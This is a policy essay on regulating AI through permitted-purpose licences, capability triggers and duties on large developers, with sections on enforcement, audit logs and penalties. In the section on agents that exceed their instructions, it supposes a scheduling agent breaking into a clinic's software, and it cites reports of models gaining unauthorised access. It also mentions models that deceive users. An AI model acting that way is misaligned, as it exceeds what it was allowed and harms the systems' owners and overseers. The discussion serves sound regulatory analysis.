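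The secrecy in clearance cases can extend to the person being checked. Under section 1681g of the U.S. Code, the bureau may leave the agency off the list of people who obtained her report if the head of the agency makes a written finding. An unfamiliar name on that list would alert her to misuse by a landlord, but she can't detect misuse by the agency this way. There are good reasons for this, since a suspected spy could otherwise learn about an investigation by asking for her credit file.

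Section 1681f is the loosest of the four because it contains no purpose requirement. A bureau may refuse a request under it, but has little reason to. Under sections 1681u and 1681v, a bureau must hand over the information once it receives a proper request, and the government can usually forbid it to tell the person concerned. A bureau that suspected the FBI of lying about an investigation would struggle to check. Both sections instead require the Attorney General to report regularly to committees of Congress.

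Congress therefore kept a list of permitted purposes for the government but took much of the checking away from the supplier. An AI company has more freedom than a credit bureau because it can still decline to sell, though Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that it may not always have that choice.

### Why a contract is not enough

Suppose the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits, and a Pentagon office later used Claude to profile Americans on a large scale. Anthropic would first have to find out, and it can't see the prompts. If an employee told a journalist, Anthropic would still need the office's records to prove a breach, and the Pentagon could say they were classified. The right to sue might also belong to the company that supplied Claude to the Pentagon rather than to Anthropic, and that company would probably want to keep its other military contracts.

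A judge would also hesitate to interfere. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Anthropic's strongest remedy would be to withhold its next model, but that would work only if no rival could offer an equally good one.

A statute would avoid most of these problems. Congress could forbid mass profiling of Americans with AI, or list the purposes for which an agency may do it, and the rule would apply whichever company supplied the model. Congress could also declare that a supplier who openly enforces a term of its contract is not a supply-chain risk, which would settle the question that divided Henderson from her colleagues. Congress might instead permit what Anthropic refused to support. Anthropic could still decline to sell for that use, but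 it could no longer argue that Congress had not considered the use.

A statute would need an overseer outside the agency, with security clearance and a right to see the records. The FBI's searches of intercepted messages improved under pressure from Justice Department lawyers and a court that could reject the FBI's rules, and no telephone or internet company could have applied that pressure. For military AI, the overseer could be an inspector general who reports to Congress, or a court that hears cases in secret. Some of the evidence may already exist, because Claude Gov records risk scores. Anthropic can't see them, but an overseer with the right clearance could.

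## Which dangers would a purpose rule leave uncovered?

A purpose rule restricts people who ask for access to a model and say what they want it for. Some of the worst dangers from AI don't involve such a request. A thief could copy a model's weights, and a developer can use its own model without anyone's permission. Partly because of dangers like these, some people would rather regulate what models can do, or the companies that build them.

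### The case for regulating use

The harm an AI model causes depends heavily on what people use it for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the same general-purpose model can help with housing decisions, legal documents and children's stories. The worry is discrimination when a landlord uses it, invented facts and leaked secrets when a lawyer does, and unsuitable material when a storyteller does. A rule for the model itself has to rely on something these uses share, such as the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to any of these harms.

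*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) makes a similar objection to a draft of the EU's AI Act. A developer can improve its model, but it can't guarantee that the model will be fair when another company uses it to grade essays. It also can't settle whether anyone should grade essays that way.

Rules on use can also draw on regulators who already know their field. Airline regulators would oversee airline AI, and medical regulators would oversee medical AI. *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) cites Nvidia and IBM as supporters of this approach, though the center itself thinks it is inadequate. Developers could experiment freely, because the duties would begin only when somebody used a model for a regulated purpose.

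Rules on technology are easier to get around than rules on purpose. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits and perhaps greater risks. Similarly, an AI developer that faces a limit on training compute can improve a small model by giving it more time to work on each answer. A purpose rule, such as a ban on pricing life insurance by voice, would apply no matter how the insurer got its depression score.

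### Free speech

In the United States, rules on use may also have a constitutional advantage. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that a language model's weights encode a body of human writing that its developers have selected and arranged, much as an editor does. If so, a law restricting publication of the weights would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is a hard test to pass. Paradis thinks precedent would support narrower laws, such as a ban on generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

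Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the opposite view of weights, because no human writes them or can read them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, and expect courts to allow an approval system for new models even if it does. The question remains open, since the best-known case, about encryption software, ended before the Supreme Court could rule.

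Rules on use can raise free-speech problems too. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive what a model produces, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objects to compulsory watermarks on AI art. A closed list of purposes for a general chatbot would be much harder to defend than a ban on a few harmful uses, because anyone wanting help with a satirical poem about the governor would need a listed purpose. Trans Union lost its free-speech argument partly because its marketing lists addressed no public issue, but people do use chatbots to write about public issues. A permissible-purpose rule is therefore easier to defend if it covers only a few abilities.

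### The case for regulating capability

When a developer fixes a fault in a model, the fix reaches every customer, whereas a rule on use requires each customer to do its own compliance work. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this burden with House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for any AI whose decisions materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, housing and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

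Suppose five developers each spend $10 million a year testing and documenting their models, or $50 million in total. If 100,000 companies instead spend $2,000 each assessing how they use AI, the total is $200 million, and most of those companies know far less about the models than the developers do. Much of the trouble with the Texas bill came from its breadth, though, and a law covering only final decisions on loans and jobs would have cost less. A permissible-purpose rule for all AI would cost more, because even people with harmless uses would have to certify them.

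Customers also can't do much about faults that arise in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a model tends to deceive people, its users will seldom be able to detect this and may be the ones it deceives.

The strongest argument for capability rules concerns irreversible harm. Rules on use often work by punishing people who break them, and punishment comes too late after an attack that kills thousands. Wang and colleagues generally favour rules on use, but they would accept technical triggers under three conditions: rules on use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. They compare the most extreme risks to those of nuclear power, where regulators control access to the materials rather than wait for an accident.

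Choosing the trigger is still difficult. A trigger based on training compute is easy to define but goes out of date. One based directly on dangerous behaviour would be more accurate, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

### Stolen and published weights

A purpose rule might prevent a danger, deter the person who would cause it, merely punish that person afterwards, or miss it altogether.

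A purpose rule would not cover stolen weights, because the thief can run the model on his own computers. A court could add a penalty for using the model without a permitted purpose, but somebody who has already risked prison to steal it is unlikely to care. The developer has to prevent the theft with good security. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a foreign government could steal a training method instead of a model and use it to build a model of its own. Neither rules about models nor rules about customers would cover this.

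When a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, a purpose rule can still deter established companies. Insurance regulators, for example, can inspect how an insurer sets prices, even if the insurer runs a published depression detector on its own servers. But the rule will miss most private individuals. Engler calls the harms they cause "proliferation harms" and gives the example of someone who adapts an image generator to make pornography of a real person. The police may catch and punish some of these people, but usually only after they have shared the pictures.

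Engler also wanted developers to give the model itself to companies that use it for purposes such as hiring or medicine, so that those companies could test it thoroughly. He admitted that this would probably make proliferation harms mildly worse. The developer would also lose its log of the companies' queries, so a legislature would have to choose between better testing by the companies and better supervision of them.

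### A developer's own use

A developer's staff can use its most powerful model months before any customer can. A purpose rule modelled on the FCRA would not cover this internal use, because there is no separate provider to demand a certification of purpose.

A legislature could extend the rule by making developers certify their own purposes to a regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade on the financial markets. If trading were not a permitted purpose, the risk that an employee would report it might deter the company. But any sensible list of permitted purposes would include AI research by developers, which carries some of the largest risks. If a developer used a model with hidden faults to train other models or to monitor for security breaches, the faults could spread through the whole company even though everyone kept to the permitted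 purpose.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a hospital has a licence to use an agent for scheduling appointments. The agent can't open a clinic's calendar, so it finds a flaw in the clinic's software, breaks in and books the patient. Nobody at the hospital asked for this. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the research institute Carnegie Endowment, models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

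A purpose rule misses this danger because the hospital certified its purpose truthfully. An auditor using the planning test of Tschantz and colleagues might even conclude that the break-in served the permitted purpose, since it got the patient an appointment. The hospital can reduce the damage by limiting the agent's tools, but a model that can find unknown flaws may get around those limits. The developer is better placed to test for this behaviour before release.

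### One attack by a licensed user

Suppose a biologist with a valid licence has used a model for vaccine research for years and then decides to start an epidemic. Checks on her identity, past work and earlier queries would find nothing suspicious. The log of her queries will help investigators afterwards, and knowing that queries are logged may deter some people, but not someone who expects to die in the attack. A purpose rule can at best punish the most determined attackers after they act.

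Even a low rate of such attacks matters when many people have licences. If 100,000 people have a licence and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting mass murder, the chance of at least one attempt is almost 10% a year and about 63% over ten years. The same rate of misuse would be excellent for credit reports, because each offence would expose only one person's finances.

Most attempts at a biological attack would probably fail. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker also needs biological material, equipment and skill, and that governments can screen orders for dangerous material. But these barriers are weakest for a licensed biologist, who may already have a laboratory. To prevent her attack, the provider would have to refuse the most dangerous answers to everyone, as OpenAI does with output associated with weapons. This limits the model's capability regardless of the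 user's purpose, and some honest researchers will lose useful answers.

### What a capability rule misses

A landlord might score applicants with a small model trained on his past decisions. If he used to reject people from certain neighbourhoods, the model will probably do so too. The model needs too little computing power for any advanced AI threshold to cover it. The Bloomberg Government article *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports a similar warning from the industry group Chamber of Progress, which said that triggers based on computing costs could miss smaller models with real-world risks.

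A purpose rule covers the landlord's model, but listing permitted purposes wouldn't make the model fair. Choosing tenants is a permitted purpose under the FCRA, and would probably be one under an AI rule. The permission would need conditions, like those the FCRA sets for employers who obtain credit reports. The landlord might have to test the model for discrimination, tell applicants that he uses it, and give reasons when he rejects them.

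### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third approach, in which the law applies to companies that spend heavily on AI development. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI.

Some proponents of regulating AI companies as a whole compare them to banks. A medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank makes a mistake elsewhere, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Similarly, an AI company can make a safe model dangerous by failing to vet an employee or by connecting the model to another system. A rule for the company can cover its security, staff and internal use, without anyone having to decide whether an updated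 model counts as a new one.

A developer might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot, because only five to ten American companies build the most advanced models, and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one. They worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to this. Their proposal also leaves out specialised systems like the landlord's.

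| Danger | Purpose rule | Capability rule | Duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Misses it | Can require security for dangerous models | Can require security for models and training methods |
| Published weights | Deters companies, misses most individuals | Can prevent publication | Can prevent publication by large developers only |
| Developer's own use | Misses it unless extended | Can cover the strongest models | Can cover all internal use |
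| Agent that exceeds its instructions | Misses it | Can require tests before release | Can require tests and incident reports |
| One attack by a licensed user | Deters some attackers, punishes others | Can require refusals for everyone | Can require safeguards and monitoring |
| Unfair tenant screening with a weak model | Can set conditions | Misses it | Misses it |

### Frontier laws in 2026

California's Senate Bill 53, a milder successor to the vetoed Senate Bill 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its capability trigger covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its company trigger adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that a state agency must review these definitions every year.

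Some of the law's duties address dangers that a purpose rule misses. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how the company secures unreleased weights and governs its internal use of its models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

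But the companies write these plans themselves. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California still has no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency is reasonable for risks nobody yet understands, but a weak safeguard against a developer that publishes a poor plan and follows it.

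New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's applies from 2027. Its legislature originally set the threshold at $100 million a year in computing spending, but the final version uses California's revenue figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois's governor signed its law in July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring outside evaluations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

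The EU's AI Act also combines triggers, but its reporting rules have a gap for misbehaving agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the Act's rules for AI systems probably wouldn't require a report of an incident that affected Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has acknowledged this gap in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

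The American state laws target disasters. CSIS explains that they define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm from an unfair tenant-screening model, or from the stalker who identifies a voice, would never reach them.

### Capability as the trigger for a purpose licence

The two kinds of rule complement each other if a capability rule determines which systems need a purpose licence and a purpose rule determines who may use them and for what.

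Under such a law, large developers would test every new model for a list of sensitive abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If a model had none of them, customers could use it without stating a purpose, subject to ordinary law and to rules for particular uses such as tenant screening. If it had any, the developer would have to host the model and reserve those abilities for licensed customers, though some answers would remain unavailable to everyone. A licence might let a hospital attack its own network to find weaknesses, or let a security firm run tests that its clients have approved.

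The list could include ordinary abilities. If voice analysis required a licence, a hospital could get one to look for depression in its patients, but a stalker could not.

This design would also spare most people from having to certify a purpose. If a provider had a million customers and 2% needed a restricted ability, only those 20,000 would have to certify, and the satirist would not. Vetted access to cybersecurity and biology models already works roughly like this, except that the companies choose which abilities to restrict and mostly set the terms.

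A federal version would probably need a new statute. Mark and Scher think agencies can't require approval for models without new authority from Congress, and they worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. Congress could set the structure and let an agency update the list of abilities through a faster procedure.

The law should require developers above a certain size to test their models for dangerous abilities, so that a company couldn't escape the law by not looking for them. But this would leave out small developers, and it couldn't recall weights that are already public. If dangerous models became common, governments might consider restricting who may possess them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They see a stronger case for making critical infrastructure harder to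 attack, partly by using the most advanced models.

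## What enforcement and auditing would an AI purpose rule need?

Suppose a legislature requires a purpose licence for a short list of sensitive abilities, including estimating a person's illnesses from their voice and medical history. A developer hosts a medical model that can do this. A software firm builds the model into a program for doctors and resells it to 200 clinics. One of them, Northside, later starts using it to screen applicants for a life insurer.

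Most of the technology for catching a violator like Northside already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people use AI models, and found commercial technology for fifteen of them, including account checks, usage limits and suspension. These ratings are mainly one person's judgement, though a second rater agreed on five of the seven they both scored. Ansari considered thirteen of the twenty methods adequate against an unsophisticated user, but only three adequate against an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal network. A purpose rule is therefore a realistic way to control clinics and insurers, but a poor defence against intelligence services.

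### Purposes an inspector can test

Northside's licence covers "diagnosis and treatment of the clinic's own patients". An inspector can check whether Northside complies, because everyone it asks about should appear in its appointment book, and the number of queries should roughly follow the number of appointments. Compliance with a licence for "healthcare" would be much harder to check, and the insurer could argue that it covered medical checks on applicants. Trans Union made a similar argument for years, claiming that "legitimate business need" included marketing.

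Even a narrow purpose leaves doubtful cases. A local employer might ask Northside to examine job applicants, who would have appointments but wouldn't be getting treatment. Before it starts, Northside needs the regulator to tell it whether the permitted purpose covers these examinations. The answer should bind the regulator, and the regulator should publish it so the other 199 clinics can rely on it too.

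The process for vetting customers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also starts with a policy on which uses should get access. A government agency can make such decisions in large numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Two months is tolerable for a clinic that wants to add a service, but not for a company under cyberattack, so urgent cases would need a faster route.

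### Checks before access

ChoicePoint approved fictitious businesses because it ignored contradictions in their paperwork. The software firm should confirm that Northside is a registered clinic and that the applicant works there. It should also check who owns Northside, since an insurer could buy a clinic to get its licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes similar checks on the owners, key staff and stated purpose of customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

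The US government has been slow to require such checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The rule was still a proposal more than a year later, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule makes an exception for recommendation systems like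 those of online shops, so a data centre that relies on the exception must know what its customer is computing. This is close to a purpose check, but it applies to bulk computing rather than individual queries.

A customer that one company refuses can try another, or split its work among several. The regulator therefore needs a register of licences that every provider can consult, listing each holder's purpose and monthly limit. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous germs and toxins in the US, works somewhat like this. As *AI Model Registries* explains, laboratories must disclose which agents they handle and who has access to them, and the government confirms this with inspections and background checks on key staff.

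*AI Model Registries* proposes requiring developers to register a model before releasing it, and businesses to verify that any advanced model they use is registered. The proposal deliberately leaves out licensing. It covers only models more powerful than those of 2024, so it might not cover Northside's medical model. A purpose regime would have to register models by their abilities instead of their size.

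### Certification at every step

Northside certifies its purpose to the software firm, which passes the certificate to the developer, much as the FCRA requires of companies that resell credit reports. The firm also gives each clinic a separate access key. If all 200 clinics shared one key, the developer would see a single account making 60,000 queries a month and couldn't tell which came from Northside. The large AI services already let customers divide their access by project or key, as Ansari notes, so this would cost little.

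The software firm could still cheat by sending an unlicensed customer's queries under Northside's key. To prevent this, each clinic could sign its queries with a secret code that the firm doesn't hold. The developer could also send each clinic a monthly statement of the queries made under its key. A clinic that made 300 queries but saw 900 on its statement would have good reason to complain.

### A log that nobody can quietly change

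For each query, the developer records the time, the clinic's licence number, the stated purpose, the question and the answer. The developer might later want to alter this log, for instance to hide a warning it had ignored. A standard method makes such changes visible:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, H(entryₙ))

H is a function that turns any text into a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each new hash, hₙ, depends on the latest log entry and the previous hash, so the hashes form a chain. Every night the developer sends the newest hash to the regulator. If the developer later edits an entry from March, every hash from that entry on will change and no longer match the regulator's copies. Because the chain uses only the hash of each entry, the developer can delete old text without breaking the chain.

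This method can't reveal queries that the developer never logged, like the FBI's filtered searches. An auditor can check for these by comparing the log with billing records, since all the services Ansari studied measure each request. If Northside paid for 700 queries and the log contains 500, the developer should have to explain the missing 200.

The developer also has to keep the log long enough for inspectors to use it. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 in a separate tier for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos. Under any of these limits, an inspector who visited Northside in December could not read what it had asked in March. For licensed abilities, the developer should probably keep the text for a little over a year, so that each annual audit reaches back to the previous one, and keep the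 hashes and monthly totals for longer.

### Northside starts screening for an insurer

Northside estimated in its application that it would make about 300 queries a month. Its licence triggers a flag at 600 and a hard stop at 1,500. In March it begins running the insurer's applicants through the model.

| Day | What happens | Who sees it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northside sends its first batch of applicants | Northside and the insurer | Nobody |
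| 9 | Its total for the month passes 600 | The developer and the software firm | The firm asks Northside to explain |
| 11 | Northside says it is running a health campaign but can't produce a leaflet or a booking | The software firm | The firm tells the developer |
| 12 | Most of 40 sampled queries ask about the risk of long-term disability, and none about treatment | A reviewer at the developer | The developer cuts Northside to 15 queries a day, and both companies report it |
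| 20 | Of 60 people in the log, 45 are missing from the appointment book | The regulator's inspector | The regulator demands the insurer's records |
| 60 | Northside and the insurer answer the accusation | An independent panel | The panel revokes the licence and fines both |

The developer limits Northside to fifteen queries a day instead of ending its access because the clinic still has real patients, and fifteen is enough for them. Neither company can prove the violation alone, since the appointment book belongs to the clinic and only the regulator can compel the insurer to hand over its records.

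The flag on day 9 proves very little. Northside might have taken over a retired doctor's patients, and most flags are false alarms when misuse is rare. If six of the 200 clinics doubled their usual volume in some month for innocent reasons, the software firm would have to make six phone calls, which is a reasonable burden. The hard stop protects people even if everyone misreads the flag, because Northside can't screen an unlimited number of applicants while the firm waits for an answer.

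A more careful clinic would send only 100 applicants a month, during office hours, and word each query as a diagnosis. It would stay below 600 and probably never trigger a flag.

### Random audits and test purchases

An inspector can catch the careful clinic only by picking clinics at random and comparing some of their queries with their appointment books. If 100 of a clinic's 400 monthly queries concern insurance applicants, a random sample of ten has about a 94% chance of including at least one. A nurse who looks up one stranger in a year of 3,600 queries is much harder to catch, because a sample of 50 has a 1.4% chance of including that query.

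US export controls give some idea of how many inspections a government can manage. In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is using American goods as it promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Its own export control officers did about 88% of them. According to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, there were only 11 such officers abroad in 2025, which implies an average of roughly 150 checks each.

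The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for these checks in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks BIS selected over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS's managers hadn't known. Thirteen of the late checks had results bad enough to put a Chinese party on a watch list, but staff had not added those parties.

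BIS also chose its targets inconsistently. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia or Belarus, found that one specialist searched shipments up to 12 months old while another went back five years. Of 676 checks, 38 found signs of a violation, and officers could not complete another 94.

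Those 38 violations don't show how common misuse is, because BIS aims its checks at suspicious shipments. The State Department runs a separate programme for weapons exports. It gave an unfavourable rating to under a third of the cases it closed in 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An AI regulator would need to check some licence holders at random to estimate how many break the rules.

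The number of inspectors depends mostly on how many customers need a licence. If 20,000 customers had one and the regulator audited 5% of them a year, it would do 1,000 audits. An audit that involves medical records could easily take three times as long as a visit to a warehouse, so each inspector might manage 50 a year, and the regulator would need 20 inspectors. If all of a provider's million customers needed licences, it would need 1,000 inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security had only 585 funded positions for all its work in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office.

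Borrowing staff to fill the gap is risky. BIS had employees from another Commerce agency do some of its checks on firearms exports, and GAO found that BIS had no good assurance that those employees were qualified or impartial.

Test purchases are a cheaper way to check whether sellers screen their customers. FTC staff contacted 45 data brokers while posing as buyers seeking information for credit, insurance or job decisions, and ten appeared willing to sell it without the required checks. An AI regulator could similarly pose as a clinic with an expired registration and see whether the software firm accepts it.

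Testers should also check which model they are testing. In August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on the router OpenRouter, free to use and with no named maker. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) treats identifying such a model as a forensic task that relies on traces its operator can't easily fake. If businesses could use only registered models, a clinic would have to avoid Ox Alpha until its maker identified itself.

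### Who checks the developer?

The regulator's inspectors can visit clinics, but someone also has to examine the developer's logging software, flags and reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors do this kind of work with access to confidential information. It recommends that audits cover the whole company, including security and internal use, and that they expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days or weeks for an AI product.

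Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. The researchers want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, which gives auditors more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's word. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was feasible as of January 2026. For now, an auditor could confirm that the developer's flags work as described, but not that the developer has no hidden way to run queries without logging them.

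Auditors who depend on a developer for fees may be reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. A purpose regime could go further by charging every provider a fee and letting the regulator assign the auditor. It should also require the auditor to examine how the provider checks customers' purposes, which ChoicePoint's assessors did not have to do.

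### When does a penalty deter?

A clinic that thinks only about money will obey the rule if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose the careful clinic charges the insurer $60 for each of 100 assessments a month. Its gain is $72,000 a year from 1,200 violations. If only random audits can catch it, p is about 5%. With good flags, tips from employees and notices to patients, p might reach 30%.

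Past credit-report cases suggest some possible penalties.

| Penalty for each query | Total penalty | Expected cost if p is 5% | Expected cost if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42, as in the Clarity case | $50,400 | $2,520 | $15,120 |
| $1,000, as in the ChoicePoint case | $1.2 million | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| $2,500, the FCRA maximum set in 1996 | $3 million | $150,000 | $900,000 |

At Clarity's penalty rate, cheating would pay even if the regulator caught every offender. At ChoicePoint's, it would pay if the regulator caught 5% of offenders but not if it caught 30%. The highest rate would in theory deter cheating at either level of detection, but a small clinic can't pay $3 million, and a fine larger than its assets adds no deterrence. Improving detection is therefore more useful than raising the maximum fine.

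The risk of losing its licence also deters a clinic that earns money from real patients. If the licence is worth $150,000 a year to the clinic, a three-year ban adds $450,000 to F. A shell company with no real patients loses nothing from a ban, so the checks before access have to keep it out.

The insurer probably gains much more than the clinic. If screening saves it $1 million a year and p is 30%, F must exceed about $3.3 million. The law should therefore punish whoever orders an out-of-purpose query as well as whoever types it. *AI Model Registries* suggests fines based on a percentage of annual turnover for developers who fail to register their models, and the same method would suit insurers.

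Punishment deters less when it comes slowly. BIS raised its penalties from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 and describes this as restoring deterrence. But when the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined BIS's work on Russia and Belarus, only seven of 290 cases had closed, and a case generally takes four or five years. For a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $1 million fine due in five years is equivalent to a fine of about $620,000 today.

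The software firm needs an incentive too, because it earns money from every query Northside makes. It shouldn't be liable for every lie a clinic tells. The "reasonable steps" standard that the FTC applied to credit-report resellers would work. A firm that never checked Northside's registration, or ignored the flag on day 9, should pay a penalty. Firms that report a customer promptly should normally be exempt, because penalizing them would discourage reporting.

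None of this covers a reseller who never joined the regime. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue people who illegally sell access to American models in China. Developers would still have to find and close the accounts those resellers use.

### Keeping the log private

A year of queries from 200 clinics would contain thousands of people's symptoms. Logs from other licensed customers might reveal unpatched security flaws or unpublished research. Thieves would want these records, and governments might too. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting. He considers it unsettled whether privacy law allows as much monitoring as enforcement needs.

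With aggregate analysis, software reads the queries and shows the auditor only totals. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly. A report might show that 80% of Northside's queries in March asked about long-term disability, compared with 3% at the average clinic. The auditor would notice Northside but couldn't prove any single violation, and the nurse's one query wouldn't stand out in the totals. The auditor also has to trust the software that sorts the queries.

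Secure hardware lets an auditor check individual queries without exposing their text. It seals off part of a computer so that not even the computer's owner can look inside, and it can prove which program is running there. The auditor's program could compare the log with the appointment book and release only the number of people who don't match. Ansari expects the hardware to be ready for AI services in two to three years. The components are already on sale, but none of the four large services in the study offered them through its standard connection for AI queries. The program would find only what its author thought to look for, and an auditor who suspected something couldn't read the next query to check.

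Under a zero-retention contract, which OpenAI offers to some customers, the provider deletes each query after answering it. This gives the best protection against theft from the provider, but leaves the auditor with only totals and whatever was flagged at the time.

For licensed abilities, a reasonable compromise would be for the clinic to store the text and the developer to store only the hashes. Google already writes some logs to storage that the customer owns. An inspector could demand the text from Northside and check it against the hashes for alterations. The request would warn Northside of the investigation, and the clinic might destroy its records. Destroying them would have to be an offence with a penalty at least as large as the one for misuse, because otherwise a guilty clinic would do better to delete everything.

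### When nobody is in the file

Enforcement in credit reporting relies heavily on people who check their own files and sue, as Nayab did. The insurer's applicants could do the same if the law gave them the right to ask whether a licensed model had assessed them, by whom, and for what purpose. The purpose matters because an applicant might recognise a clinic near her home without realising that it had worked for her insurer.

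Many AI queries don't name anyone. If a licensed laboratory uses a biology model for work outside its licence, no individual will notice an odd entry in their own file. In cybersecurity, the network's owner can sometimes provide this check by confirming whether it authorised a test. In other fields, the regulator has to create a substitute.

Employees could report violations, since they often know what their employer is doing. If a receptionist at Northside could claim 20% of a $1.2 million penalty, she would have a strong reason to report the insurer's lists. But rewards attract false accusations, and they don't help when someone breaks the rules alone and tells nobody.

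The best substitute is probably a public office with its own power to sample queries at random from the logs, question licence holders and sue them. It should be separate from the office that grants licences, whose staff may not want to expose their own mistakes. Justice Department lawyers had a similar role in checking the FBI's searches.

### Small customers and appeals

Much of the cost of a licence is fixed. If paperwork, training and record-keeping cost $6,000 a year, a hospital with 100,000 queries pays 6 cents per query, while a doctor working alone with 300 pays $20. The software firm can reduce the cost by preparing one set of forms and one logging system for all 200 clinics. The regulator could also offer a simpler licence with a low monthly limit.

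Small customers also need government advice, because a doctor working alone can't hire lawyers to replace it as a large exporter can. The Commerce Department has recently offered less advice on export control. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that penalties rose while government training and outreach slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes an agency that concentrates on enforcement and engages less with industry, and proposes ways to keep the burden manageable.

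Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that licences protect the companies that already have them, as he saw with radio frequencies. This warning applies more to licences for AI developers than to purpose licences, which any number of clinics can hold. But he also recalls shutting down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects people to run "pirate AI" on free models in the same way. Doctors will be more tempted to try an unlicensed model if licences are hard to get.

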